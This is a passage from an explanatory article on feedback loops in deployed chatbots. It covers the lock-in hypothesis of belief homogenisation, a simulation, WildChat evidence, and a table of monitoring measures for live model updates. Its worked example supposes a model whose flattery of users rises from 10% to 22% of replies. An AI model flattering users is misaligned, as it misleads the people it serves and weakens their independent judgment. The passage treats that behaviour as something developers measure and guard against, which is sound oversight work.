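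They also paired two small language models, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, and trained each only on data from the other. Each model's scores hardly changed on its own task but improved on the other model's inputs. Tests limited to a product's main task would have missed this change. In theory, the pair settles at a stable point if each round includes enough real data, and the performance gap from training on real data alone grows at most in proportion to the share of generated data. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped error, as Perdomo and colleagues' result does.

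### Evidence from real users

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts people see, have learned from their users' clicks for years. Researchers have looked for echo chambers in them with randomised trials, observational studies and simulations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists many studies that found them and several that did not, and reports that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion. Recommenders adapt to each person, whereas a chatbot's shared weights adapt to everyone at once, so a chatbot may be more likely to make people think alike than to divide them.

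Lock-in, as Qiu and colleagues use the word, means that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In their mathematical model, users tell an AI what they believe, the AI combines their reports, and the users treat its answer as independent evidence. They are partly hearing their own views again, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. With $N-1$ users, the group settles on a false belief if

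$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

where $\lambda_1$ is how much the AI trusts the users and $\lambda_2$ how much they trust it, with 1 meaning as much as they trust their own evidence. For 100 users, values just above 0.1 are enough. But people may trust each source less as the group grows, so having millions of users doesn't automatically satisfy the condition.

The researchers also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that had only their own opinions to draw on, and on all four topics they converged near one extreme. No new evidence could enter the conversation, which made convergence more likely than in real life.

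The evidence from real users comes from about 838,000 WildChat conversations over a year. The study measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages, and looked for changes at three dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The trend turned downwards at all three dates, but over the whole year variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

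Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Versions were not assigned at random, and the new versions may not have learned from these particular users. A narrower range of ideas also doesn't mean that people's beliefs had become false. The researchers point out that companies with their own chatbots could get a much clearer answer by running a randomised experiment.

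### What to monitor

Developers have to prepare for most of these checks before the first live update, because they can't save the original model or set aside a random group of users afterward.

| Measure | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set, run on every version and on the original model | Finding changes in the model, and in the grader if the original's score moves | Kinds of request that nobody made when staff wrote the test |
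| Distance from the original as well as from the last version | Finding many small steps in one direction | Whether the change is good, and narrow changes that do harm |
| A group of users kept on an older version | Finding effects on what people ask, believe and prefer | Influence that the older version has too |
| Delayed outcomes | Finding harm that appears after the rating | Harm that people never notice, and people who can't be reached |
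| Variety of requests and outputs | Finding the loss of rare topics and styles | A false belief expressed in many different ways |
| Exit surveys | Finding out why people leave | People who don't reply, or who stay but use the product less |
| Balanced replay of old examples | Slowing the loss of rare abilities | Needs that have arisen since, and faults in the old examples |

The original model also helps to separate changes in the model from changes in its users. Suppose the original model flatters the user in 10% of its replies to a sample of January's requests and 14% of its replies to a sample of June's, while the current model does so in 15% and 22%. Flattery has risen by 12 percentage points, from 10% to 22%. The change in requests alone accounts for 4 points, the change in the model alone accounts for 5, and the other 3 come from the two changes acting together. This comparison doesn't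 show whether the model caused the requests to change.

To find out whether its updates are changing what users ask for, the developer needs a comparison group. It can pick new users at random and give them a version that changes only every six months, apart from urgent security and safety fixes. If their requests shift in the same way as everyone else's, the cause is probably something other than the updates. The group must stay on the older version for months because users need time to get used to a different style, such as longer or shorter answers.

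The group also needs to be large enough to detect small differences. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 72% of users staying requires about 4,200 people in the group, or 2% of 210,000 users. The developer must count the people who leave either version, or the comparison will cover only satisfied users. Even then, people in the two groups may talk to each other or read the same AI-written web pages, which makes the measured difference smaller than the real one.

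For delayed outcomes, facts are more reliable than opinions, because Bob would still approve of the conspiracy theories a month later. Exit surveys can be useful even with few replies. In the invented product, 3,721 people left over three updates. If 5% of them answered, the developer would have about 186 replies, about 72% of them from people who wanted brief answers, assuming both groups were equally willing to reply.

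One way to measure variety is entropy, which Qiu and colleagues used for the topics in users' messages. If $p_i$ is the share of outputs of kind $i$, then

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

and $\exp(H)$ is the effective number of kinds. Eight equally common styles of answer give 8. If one style grows to 65% and the other seven shrink to 5% each, the figure falls to about 3.8, although all eight still exist. Entropy barely reacts when something very rare disappears, so the developer should also keep a list of rare but important requests and test each one. A fall in variety may also be harmless, for example when a product attracts more specialists.

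Replay means mixing old examples into each update. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes evidence that a high enough share of real data is critical to keeping models stable, but nobody has established what that share should be for a live feedback loop. People should have written or checked the replayed examples, since replaying old outputs that users merely liked would preserve the old bias. Each type of task and user also needs a quota of examples, to avoid the imbalance that may have narrowed Kongsilp's small models. Where privacy rules and users' consent allow, the quotas should include requests from people who have left, since they no longer send feedback.
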